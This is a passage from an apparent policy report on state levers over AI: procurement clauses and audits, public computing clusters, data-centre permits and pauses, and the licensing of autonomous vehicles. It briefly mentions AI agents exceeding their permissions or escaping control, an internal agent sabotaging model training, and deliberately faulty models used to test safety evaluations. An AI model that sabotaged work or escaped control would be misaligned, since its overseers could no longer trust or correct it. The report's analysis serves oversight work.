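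A state may therefore choose what it buys and how the supplier does the work, but it may not use its purchases to punish unrelated conduct that Congress has put under federal control. *Gould* applies little to AI development until Congress passes a general statute on it. Such a statute could restrict state purchasing without mentioning it. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies doing business in Myanmar, because Congress had left those sanctions to the president (Route Fifty, 2000).

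The Commerce Clause also limits the conditions a state can put in its contracts. Alaska once sold timber on condition that buyers process it in Alaska. In a case about that requirement, *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a state may not impose contract conditions with "a substantial regulatory effect outside of that particular market". They were not a majority, but a vendor's lawyers would certainly cite them.

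### Two clauses compared

A clause requiring an independent audit of the model supplied under a contract resembles the condition in *Boston Harbor*. Federal appeals judges have asked whether a condition reflects the government's own interest in efficient purchasing, judged against what private buyers do, and whether its scope is narrow, a test set out in a partial dissent that Cetient reproduces. A hospital might well ask for the same audit before giving an agent access to patients' records. The audit clause passes both parts of this test. It would probably survive the FRONTIER Act too, because the bill exempts state purchases.

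A state might also include a clause that requires the vendor to change how it trains all its models, most of which the state will never use. In a footnote, the four justices in the Alaska case gave a very similar example. They wrote that if any contract condition were acceptable, Boston could have imposed its local hiring rule on every project of any employer that did business with the city. A court would probably treat the training clause as regulation. The clause could still be valid, but the state would lose its exemption and have to defend it under the *Pike* balancing test, and a federal law on AI development could preempt it.

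Conditions on a government's own purchase are harder to separate from wider regulation when it buys a frontier model than when it buys work on a harbour, because even a condition about how the supplied model was trained may affect customers in every state. A cautious buyer would specify how the system must behave and let the vendor decide whether to fine-tune a separate version, add filters or retrain.

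### What governments have put in writing

California has gone furthest in using purchasing orders. Governor Gavin Newsom's 2023 order led to guidelines for buying generative AI. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), dated 30 March, gave two departments 120 days to recommend certifications in which vendors "attest to and explain their policies and safeguards". The order names three subjects: illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, harmful bias, and violations of civil rights and liberties. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention agents that exceed their permissions or escape control.

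The certifications "may be incorporated" into state contracting, so Newsom could adopt none of them. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026), called the order "legally modest". The order also does not require anyone to check what a vendor attests. Independent auditors might do that later, since the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) set a May 2027 deadline for the criteria auditors must meet.

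The March order also asked for ways to keep the state from contracting with companies that courts have found to have "unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties". This looks similar to Wisconsin's list. California could more easily defend excluding a company that broke the state's own privacy law than one that broke a law whose remedy Congress left to a federal agency.

The best evidence of what vendors disclose comes from the GovAI Coalition, which San José launched in 2023 and which now has members in about 900 government agencies. The coalition publishes a model vendor agreement that agencies can adapt and an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed vendors and officials. Vendors explained the purpose of their products well, but 21 of the FactSheets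 reported no performance results, and 22 got the lowest score for describing training data. One vendor wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods".

Some vendors told the researchers they saw the FactSheet as a chance to stand out from competitors. The coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable register, so they partly serve as advertising. It reviews them mainly for completeness, not accuracy. Kuehnert and colleagues still find them useful for starting a conversation. For example, an official who reads that a vendor controls bias through "mandatory human review" can ask who does the reviewing. Their study measured disclosure, so it can't show whether agencies that used FactSheets bought safer systems.

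Ontario puts the main duty on the buyer. Its Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive, in effect since December 2024, requires ministries and provincial agencies to manage the risks of the AI they use, including systems they buy. A 2024 statute also lets the province set AI rules for other public bodies, such as hospitals and school boards. Putting the duty on the buyer avoids any argument about whether the province may regulate vendors, since it plainly may instruct its own ministries, but this approach depends on officials getting the information they need from the vendor.

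### What a contract is worth to the vendor

Suppose a state buys $50 million of AI a year from a vendor with $50 billion in annual revenue. The state provides 0.1% of that revenue. If it demands a change to all the vendor's training that would cost $500 million a year, the vendor will give up the contract, because complying would cost ten times what the state pays.

Forty such states buying together would spend $2 billion, or 4% of the vendor's revenue. The same change would cost a quarter of what they pay, so the vendor might at least negotiate. Pooling would give the states more bargaining power, but it would not strengthen their legal position. In *Gould*, the Court treated similar bans in other states as a point against Wisconsin, because each ban took more control away from the federal board.

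The state is in a much stronger position if the condition covers only the system supplied. The vendor then compares the cost of complying with the value of the contract, and its other revenue hardly matters. A $1 million audit is 2% of a $50 million contract, and the vendor can add it to the price. The same audit would double the price of the median contract in EPIC's data, so small buyers need to share one audit.

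States already have a way to buy together. More than four in five of the contracts in EPIC's data went through NASPO ValuePoint, a cooperative programme in which one lead state negotiates terms that others can adopt. Sanders argues that states acting together can in effect create national policy, but Kim and Kesari point out that a weak contract spreads as easily as a strong one. Utah started many of these agreements, so a good audit clause in its contracts might have more effect than one in a much larger state that buys alone.

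Many state contracts are with consultancies such as Deloitte and Accenture rather than with the model's developer. The consultancy would have to get the audit from the developer, which has made no commitment to the state. Even the federal government, a far bigger customer, has had to bargain. Its purchasing agency's new AI contract language took effect on 19 October with changes that industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

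### Audits and insurance as conditions of sale

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments ask for much more than a FactSheet. Outside experts with secure access to confidential information would verify a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Governments would write these audits into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. The paper also urges national governments to require explicit insurance cover for AI risks from the frontier companies that sell to them. A state could do the same, and would have good reason to, because a vendor's promise to pay for damage is worth less if its insurer can later argue that the policy never covered AI.

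Brundage and colleagues want the audits to cover the whole company, including its internal use of models. Requiring such audits through purchasing would give a state some oversight of the developer's internal activities, and the state could justify part of this as an ordinary buyer's concern. If an internal AI agent had sabotaged the training of the model the state is buying, for example, the purchased model would be faulty. An audit of research models with no connection to the product would be harder to justify.

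They do not expect purchasing to be enough on its own. It appears in two of their eight recommendations, and the others include accrediting auditors, creating a body to supervise them, and funding research into better methods. They define four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so a state could require the highest level in a contract today, but no auditor could provide it.

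### Which risks purchasing reaches

Purchasing works best against agents that act wrongly inside government systems. The state decides what the agent may access, owns the records it works on, and can revoke its access without asking a court or the vendor. Purchasing can also protect residents from bad decisions like those MiDAS made. It does little to protect a teenager who talks to a chatbot at home, and it affects road accidents only through the vehicles a state buys or hires.

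A contract can limit misuse through the state's own accounts, but it doesn't bind someone who builds a weapon with the public version of a model or with stolen weights. A state can address misalignment inside a developer only if the vendor accepts a company-wide audit, and a vendor that gets 0.1% of its revenue from the state can refuse. Competitive pressure might ease slightly if audited companies won more public business, but a frontier developer would slow down only for a large pool of buyers. Purchasing terms could not have prevented even the false tip in Philadelphia, because the agent was Anthropic's and the police had not bought it.

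## Public computing and permits for data centres

A state has two powers over computing that are more direct than purchasing contracts, which give it little influence over the computers companies use to train models. It can build its own computers and choose who uses them, and it can help decide whether a company may build a data centre, a warehouse of servers for training and running large models.

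### California's plan and New York's machines

California has not yet built CalCompute, its planned public computing cluster. SB 53, the state's 2025 safety law for frontier developers, provides for a 14-member consortium to design it, preferably within the University of California. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, requires only a framework for the cluster. The consortium must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and then dissolve, and none of this takes effect until the legislature appropriates money for it. In August 2026, the State of California's register of agency reports showed no filing under the entry *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*. An outside group has asked for donations to write the report itself and deliver it to the state, according to Manifund's *CalCompute Framework Report Research Funding*.

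New York already has working machines through Empire AI, which Governor Kathy Hochul announced in 2024. It now has more than $500 million in public and private backing, according to SUNY, the state university system. The state is providing up to $340 million in capital funding, CNYBJ reports. The first system, Alpha, has 104 Nvidia H100 chips, according to UAlbany's *Empire AI Alpha*. The second, Beta, has 288 of the newer B200 chips, according to UAlbany's *Empire AI Beta*. UBNow (2026) reports that Beta cost $40 million and came fully online in August 2026 with 11 times Alpha's training capacity. A third system, Gamma, should be fully operational in the first half of 2028, according to Columbia University's *Empire AI*.

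Researchers at Empire AI's ten member universities and institutes submit proposals to get time on its machines. Those who already had access to Alpha had to apply again to keep it, according to the University at Buffalo's *Additional Computational Resources*. Before Beta opened, Empire AI counted more than 250 researchers and over 85 projects, and named healthcare among the fields that had benefited.

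### Public and private computing compared

SpaceX's planned data centre at Starbase, Texas, illustrates how large private sites have become. It would cost $24 billion and have its own gas plant of about 750 megawatts, according to Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*. SpaceX may use the site more to run models than to train them, so it is only a rough guide to the size of a training cluster.

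If each modern AI chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, Beta's 288 chips need 576 kilowatts, or about 0.6 megawatts. The Starbase plant could power 375,000 such chips, about 1,300 times as many. The gap in cost is smaller, since $24 billion is 600 times $40 million.

SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, Beta performs 2.9 × 10¹⁷ a second. It would need about 11 years to reach the threshold, even if it did nothing else. The 375,000 chips would reach it in about three days. UAlbany says Beta can train trillion-parameter models. It may well have enough memory, but it is far too slow to train one to a frontier developer's standard.

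### What safety researchers could do with it

Much useful safety research doesn't require a frontier training run. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, requires the model's weights and enough chips to run it many times. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of eight of Beta's chips. Researchers could also test how much help an open-weight model gives with weapons and how easily someone can remove its safeguards. These tests would be valuable to a state because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Researchers could also train small models with deliberate faults, as others did with Hacker-Opus, and check whether safety tests catch the faults.

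A university can study the weights of a closed model only if the developer agrees. A public cluster of this size also can't reproduce the training that produces the most capable models, so researchers using it would miss any fault that appears only at that scale. They also can't use the cluster to observe what AI agents do inside a company. Columbia notes that Empire AI isn't certified for sensitive personal data, which would rule out, for example, a study of chatbot conversations in which users discuss their health.

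Access conditions could steer this research at little cost. A state might reserve a tenth of Beta, about 29 chips, for safety work. That would be enough to run three copies of a trillion-parameter model all year. The state could also require users to publish negative results, or to warn a developer before disclosing a way around its safeguards. According to UAlbany, Empire AI requires projects on both systems to fit a mission of "responsible AI research for public good". A cancer researcher could meet that condition as easily as someone studying misalignment, and it sets aside no computing time for safety.

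CalCompute could do better, because its consortium must recommend how to choose users and projects. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the cluster's purpose as supporting "AI research and safety testing". The statute's wording is broader, covering AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", so the consortium could satisfy it without prioritizing safety testing. Even a cluster devoted to safety would reduce misuse and misalignment only indirectly, by producing methods and warnings that developers could ignore.

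### Who approves a data centre

A company that wants to build a large data centre deals with several authorities, each of which considers only part of the project.

| What the company needs | Who usually decides | What they consider |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning, site plan and building permits | Town, city or county | Location, size, noise, safety of the building |
| Wetlands, water and stormwater permits | Mostly the state environmental agency | Damage to land and water |
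| Air permit | Usually the state environmental agency | Emissions from backup generators or an on-site gas plant |
| Grid connection | Utility and grid operator, under state or federal rules | Whether the network can carry the load |
| Electricity tariff | State utility commission, for most private utilities | Price, and who pays for new lines and plants |
| Use of state land | The agency that manages the land | Terms of the lease or easement |

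Many companies also count on a tax exemption, which the legislature has to create. Since 2015, Texas has offered qualifying large data centres a 20-year exemption from sales tax.

A company can avoid some of these authorities by changing its data centre's design. Developers have begun to build their own gas plants to escape long waits for a grid connection, but Thomas (2026) points out in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* that they then need an air permit. The governor often controls the office that issues it.

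### Pauses and tariffs

Local governments acted on data centres before state legislatures did. *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) cites a tracker that had recorded 28 local restrictions by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later. Early in 2026, MultiState counted 14 bills for statewide moratoriums, none of which had passed a chamber. Maine's legislature then passed one, but the governor vetoed it in April, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*.

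New York imposed the first statewide pause on 14 July, by executive order. The state's environmental agency cannot process discretionary permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more until the state completes an environmental review, which Governor Hochul expects to take about a year. The order does not affect local permits or applications that were already complete, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). It exempts research facilities, which include Empire AI, according to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a threshold of 20 megawatts. In early December the bill had still not reached Hochul, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*.

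Texas's pause was broader but lasted only a few months. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott halted new grid connections for data centres pending an audit. Companies had asked for 474 gigawatts of new power, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). In September he extended the pause to state environmental permits. Mesa reports that some construction permits still went through, because the permitting agency's filing system approved them automatically. The agency suspended 17 approvals and went back to paper.

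Abbott lost re-election on 3 November. By 16 November the agency was issuing permits again, before the grid operator had published its findings. One of the first permits went to the gas plant for SpaceX's site. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised her own moratorium.

In September, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek told state agencies to stop work until July 2027 on data centre companies' requests to use or buy state land, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*. KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026) quotes her as saying, "This is what I can do right now under Oregon law." OPB's *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026) reports that officials in eastern Oregon, where Amazon has driven much of the growth, doubted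 that the pause would slow expansion there. In October, Kotek went further and asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, according to DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*.

All three governors gave much the same reasons, citing electricity costs, pressure on the grid, water, and the effects on nearby communities, and none gave what the computers would be used for as a reason.

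Special electricity tariffs address the complaint about cost more directly than a pause does. A utility commission can put large data centres in a separate rate class, so that they, rather than households, pay for the lines and power plants they require. New York's pending bill would create such a class, as would a Pennsylvania bill that had passed the House by the spring of 2026. The Pennsylvania bill would also charge data centres of 100 megawatts or more $500,000 a year to help poorer households with energy bills, according to S&P Global (2026). A 100-megawatt site running at full capacity uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so the charge comes to about 0.06 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is too little to change a developer's plans.

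Texas adopted Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. According to Troutman, the law requires electricity users of 75 megawatts or more to disclose information and accept power cuts when the grid runs short.

### Safety conditions on a building permit

The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, wants states to treat data centres and AI as one problem. Its *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* says that regulating AI "goes hand in hand with data center regulation". A state could link the two by making permits conditional on safety. For example, it could refuse a data centre an air permit unless an independent auditor examined every frontier model trained there. A company with billions of dollars at stake would take such a condition seriously.

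An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. An official who grants air permits may consider a data centre's emissions, but not whether a model trained there is misaligned. The legislature would have to write a safety condition into law, and it might then as well regulate the developer directly. The US Constitution also restricts what a government can demand in return for permission to build. Since *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Supreme Court has required an "essential nexus" between the harm a project would do and any land the government takes as a condition, and it later applied the same rule to money. A duty to carry out an audit might fall outside that rule, but a levy on builders to fund alignment research would probably be subject to it.

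A federal ban on state rules for AI development, like the one in the June 2026 draft bill, could override the condition too, even though it would be part of a permit. Californian cities also face an obstacle in state law, because SB 53 preempts local regulation of frontier models, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

Tax incentives are a better way to impose conditions, since a company that dislikes the terms can build without the money. Texas's sales tax is 6.25%, so a company that buys $10 billion of exempt equipment saves $625 million, far more than the cost of a $1 million audit. Courts would still treat the state as a regulator under the Commerce Clause, because the Supreme Court has held that giving a tax credit is not buying or selling. But these incentives are losing support in both parties. Mesa reports that 23 Texas senators back a bill to repeal the exemption, and if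 it passes, the state will have no exemption to attach conditions to.

### What a permit doesn't show

Even a lawful condition would be hard to enforce, because a site permit reveals almost nothing about what happens on the computers. Trinity Consultants' *New York Pauses NYSDEC Permitting with First Moratorium for Large Data Centers* notes that New York's environmental agency may now ask applicants whether their projects involve a data centre at all. States that want more information have mostly asked about energy and water use. McWard (2026), of the National Conference of State Legislatures, lists bills that require operators to report both. Nebraska enacted one in 2026, and New Jersey's governor vetoed another in 2025.

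An inspector can't tell from an electricity meter whether a model is being trained or serving customers, let alone whether it is misaligned. The operator can switch the same chips from one job to the other without a new permit. The permit holder may not know what the chips are being used for, because cloud companies such as Amazon rent their computers to others.

The size thresholds don't fit the risk either. A site just below New York's limit of 50 megawatts could hold almost 25,000 chips. On the same assumptions as before, these would perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks, enough to train what California calls a frontier model. Hochul chose the limit with the grid in mind, and it may be sensible for that purpose.

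A state could instead require data centre operators to report any customer whose training run exceeds a set number of operations. Officials would then know where frontier training takes place, which they cannot learn from building permits. They would still depend on the developer for information about the model.

### Slower, or somewhere else

A developer can train in one state and sell in another, so a pause in a single state is easy to avoid. Pauses are harder to avoid if many large states act together. Thomas counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect had imposed or promised a pause by 4 November. These states have 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, 41% of the national total.

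That leaves roughly 228 gigawatts in other states. Another 56.7 gigawatts, equal to about 75 sites with the power of SpaceX's, is already under construction across the country and is less exposed because the pledges concern new building. Many of the planned projects may never have gone ahead anyway. Data centres in Texas had requested over 400 gigawatts, while Thomas's tracker shows 88.4 gigawatts of planned capacity there, so some of the projects a pause removes may have existed only as applications. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) reports that local bans and restrictions had blocked or delayed an estimated $64 billion in projects by August, less than the cost of three Starbases.

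Siting limits would most likely move some projects and delay others by a year or two, with little effect on the models companies are training now. Long pauses in most of the large states could slow development, though companies might then build abroad. A shortage of chips wouldn't necessarily make models safer. Developers that already have large clusters would gain an advantage over newer rivals, and a company short of computing might cut safety tests before it cut training runs.

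Permits cover the physical effects of data centres, such as pollution and strain on the grid, but these are outside the six kinds of AI risk. Permits don't affect how a chatbot treats its users or what someone does with stolen weights. Control over electricity might help in an emergency, since an AI system can't run on a computer without power. But Texas wrote its curtailment rule for grid shortages, and a site with its own gas plant could keep running. Officials would also need to know that something had gone wrong, and even OpenAI's staff misjudged the warning before the Hugging Face break-in.

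## Vehicle licensing and the record of autonomous vehicle laws

A permit for a driverless car covers how the car drives, whereas a data centre permit covers the building but not what its computers do. The agency that issues the driverless car permit can revoke it if the car drives badly. California has issued such permits since 2014, so their record is probably the best evidence of what a state can achieve by licensing an AI system.

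### Who regulates the car, and who regulates the driver

The federal government regulates vehicle design. Congress gave it that job in 1966, as California acknowledges in its own rules (Justia's *California Code of Regulations*), and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now writes the safety standards. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply. NHTSA doesn't approve models before they go on sale, but it can investigate defects and order recalls. States test drivers, register vehicles, and write and enforce traffic laws.

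This arrangement treats the car and the driver as separate. In a robotaxi, the software is both the driver and part of the vehicle. A robotaxi that drives into a closed lane therefore has a defect, which concerns NHTSA, and has broken a traffic rule, which concerns the state.

Federal and California regulators both dealt with Waymo's trouble with roadworks in 2026. After 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May, the company filed a voluntary recall with NHTSA and kept its cars off highways until it could update their software, according to Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The cars later returned to highways and drove into more work zones, which led the California DMV to ban them from freeways in November. The recall covered the whole fleet, but Waymo designed the remedy. The DMV's order applies only in California,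 but it stays in place until Waymo corrects the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. An earlier Waymo recall dealt with the cars' behaviour around stopped school buses (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*), which local police would handle if the driver were human.

Several federal proposals would change the division of authority between states and the federal government. The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal statute dedicated to autonomous vehicle safety, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. It would set federal standards, preempt state laws on the subject and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February. Smart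 Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew as a co-sponsor and voted no.

The bill relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a stated use. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a state could not block the sale of a driving system whose maker had the required federal safety case, and could not impose some crash-reporting duties. It would keep its traffic, registration, inspection and insurance laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) supports the bill as a remedy for a patchwork of state rules. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, described some of the proposals before the committee as "anti-consumer gifts to industry". The limit on crash reports deserves more attention than it has had because, like the FRONTIER Act, it would leave states with the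 power to punish a company but take away some of the information they need to do so.

A separate bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, contains the first federal framework for driverless trucks. A House committee advanced it in May (Holland & Knight, 2026). The bill would override state laws that require a human driver in a highly automated truck (Office of Rep. Fong, *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*). The Trump administration is also writing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Those federal rules would regulate behaviour that state traffic codes have always covered.

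### California's permits

A company needs up to four permissions before it can sell driverless rides in California. For ordinary cars they work like this:

| Permission | Who grants it | What the company needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Trained test drivers and proof that it can pay $5 million in damages |
| Driverless testing | DMV | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver |
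| Deployment without a driver | DMV | 50,000 miles of driverless testing and a safety case |
| Carrying passengers as a business | Public Utilities Commission | The matching DMV permit and the commission's own approval |

The mileage minimums date from April 2026. California had previously banned self-driving heavy trucks, which now need 500,000 miles at each stage, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists 36 companies that hold a permit to test with a driver, but only six that have received one for driverless testing and three for driverless deployment.

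The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a safety case that covers the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations, among other things. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review it. A company official signs the plans and reports under penalty of perjury, and the DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk.

Each permit applies to an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the company has designed its cars. A company that wants to add an area or type of road, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, must update its safety case and test for another 25,000 miles. The list of changes that need approval doesn't include software updates, even though an update can change how every car in the fleet drives.

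California's minimum of 50,000 miles is too low to show that a car is safe. If fatal crashes happen at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that a car's rate is no higher than *r*, a company has to drive about 3/*r* miles with no deaths. The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) puts this at 275 million miles for the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That is 5,500 times California's minimum. The requirement can still expose gross faults, and it gives the DMV time to learn how a company behaves when something goes wrong.

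The Public Utilities Commission regulates the taxi service and the DMV regulates the driving, so a company can have one permission without the other. In November 2025, Waymo had the DMV's approval for a larger operating area but still needed the commission's approval to serve San Diego, CBS News reported. The 2026 rules did not change the commission's requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

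### Reports, notices and suspension

Companies must send the DMV their crash reports in the federal format, even if the federal government stops requiring those reports. They also report miles driven, system failures, and "immobilisations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. The DMV used to learn about stuck cars from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly.

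During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also declare an area closed, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave or avoid it.

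Police could not ticket a driverless car, because a traffic ticket needs a driver. In 2025, officers in San Bruno watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and had nobody to cite, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. AB 1777, a 2024 statute, created the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which an officer has been able to issue to the manufacturer since 1 July 2026. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

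The notice carries no fine. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies autonomous vehicle safety, doubts that this matters much. He told ABC7 San Francisco in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a ticket of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and he saw some validity in the view that recording violations is enough. Whether it is enough depends on how the DMV uses the record. The DMV says repeated violations can lead to a restriction or suspension, but California has set no threshold for manufacturers like the number of points at which a human driver loses a licence. The DMV may also miss violations, because an officer can leave the notice in the car after a traffic stop, and the DMV then relies on the company to submit it.

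The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before it suspends a deployment permit. It can act at once if the company has misrepresented safety information or if its cars pose an imminent hazard. The company can then demand a hearing within 21 days, but the cars stay off the road in the meantime. Since April 2026 the DMV can also cut the size of a fleet, rule out certain roads or hours, or require a person in the car. The November order against Waymo appears to use this power, since it barred the cars from freeways but not from city streets. Before then the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it was reluctant to do either. The Assembly's staff found that the DMV had acted against just two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise.

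### Cruise

In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, expand its robotaxi service to all hours. Within days its cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to shut the company down, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran into her and stopped. The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

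Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and its staff did not mention the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Eleven days later it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, citing the danger and the misrepresentation.

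Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself" and that a poor internet connection had interrupted it. The firm found no proof of intent to deceive, but it blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. Cruise's motive for the omission mattered little to the DMV, because an agency deciding whether cars can stay on the road needs to know that one of them dragged a woman beneath it.

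Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days after the suspension, recalled 950 cars, and lost its chief executive and about a quarter of its staff. It paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report to federal investigators. It never regained its California driverless permits, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it. The penalties came to about 0.02% of that sum. Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise far more than the penalties did, though General Motors also cited the cost of scaling up and growing competition when it ended the funding.

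### Uber, Arizona and the looser states

In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without a testing permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a person sat behind the wheel to monitor the car. California's DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars a week later. The next day, Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, which required no special permit and whose governor, Doug Ducey, had invited the company.

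On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major accidents, found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, and the test driver was looking at her phone. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Governor Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash.

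A permit requirement like California's might not have saved Herzberg's life, because Uber obtained a California permit in 2017 and could have run the same software with the same driver in San Francisco. The board recommended that Arizona require something more specific than a permit. Companies would submit a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive test drivers, and experts would assess the plan before testing began.

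Arizona still relies largely on companies to certify themselves, and no state official has to approve a safety case. A 2021 law requires the operator of a driverless car to give the state a plan for dealing with police and a written statement that the car can obey traffic laws and stop safely if its system fails.

Texas also let companies operate without a state permit until 28 May 2026, when SB 2807 began requiring commercial operators to have an authorisation, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Operators must insure and register the vehicle, fit a recording device, file a plan for first responders and be able to comply with traffic laws, according to the Texas DMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). The public can file complaints, but The Dallas Express reports that the department is unlikely to act unless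 a car's behaviour could cause serious injury or death. Most of the 1,593 stoppages in San Francisco would probably fall below that threshold, although a stopped robotaxi is dangerous when it blocks an ambulance.

Canada divides responsibility similarly. The federal government sets vehicle standards, and the provinces regulate drivers and roads. In 2016, Ontario opened a ten-year pilot in which organisations apply to the province to test automated vehicles, and since 2019 it has allowed tests without a driver under stricter conditions. British Columbia banned the more highly automated vehicles from its roads in 2024.

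Uber could leave San Francisco easily because it was only testing. A robotaxi service has to stay where its passengers are, so a state has more leverage over a company with customers than over one with prototypes. Pony.ai was also only testing in California in 2021, when one of its cars hit a road divider and the DMV took away its permit. The company later got a permit back but has since moved its operations to China. Training and internal use are a frontier developer's equivalent of testing, and they are at least as easy to move as Uber's test cars.

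Texas's experience suggests that states with loose rules may tighten them once many driverless cars are on the road. Texas did so about eight years after its legislature first allowed the cars in 2017.

### What the crash data show

Kusano and colleagues (2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million miles with no one at the wheel to those of human drivers in the same cities and on the same types of road. In collisions between vehicles at intersections, Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag went off (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. None of the 11 crash types examined was significantly more common.

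The researchers work for Waymo, but they took their crash data from federally required reports, so outsiders can check it. The human crash rate is less certain because people don't report every minor crash, and the researchers had to estimate how many were missing. The study covers too few miles to show whether Waymo prevents deaths. At the national average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause roughly 0.7 deaths over that distance. The data end in January 2025, ten months before Waymo opened its highway service to the public, so they provide no evidence about freeway work zones.

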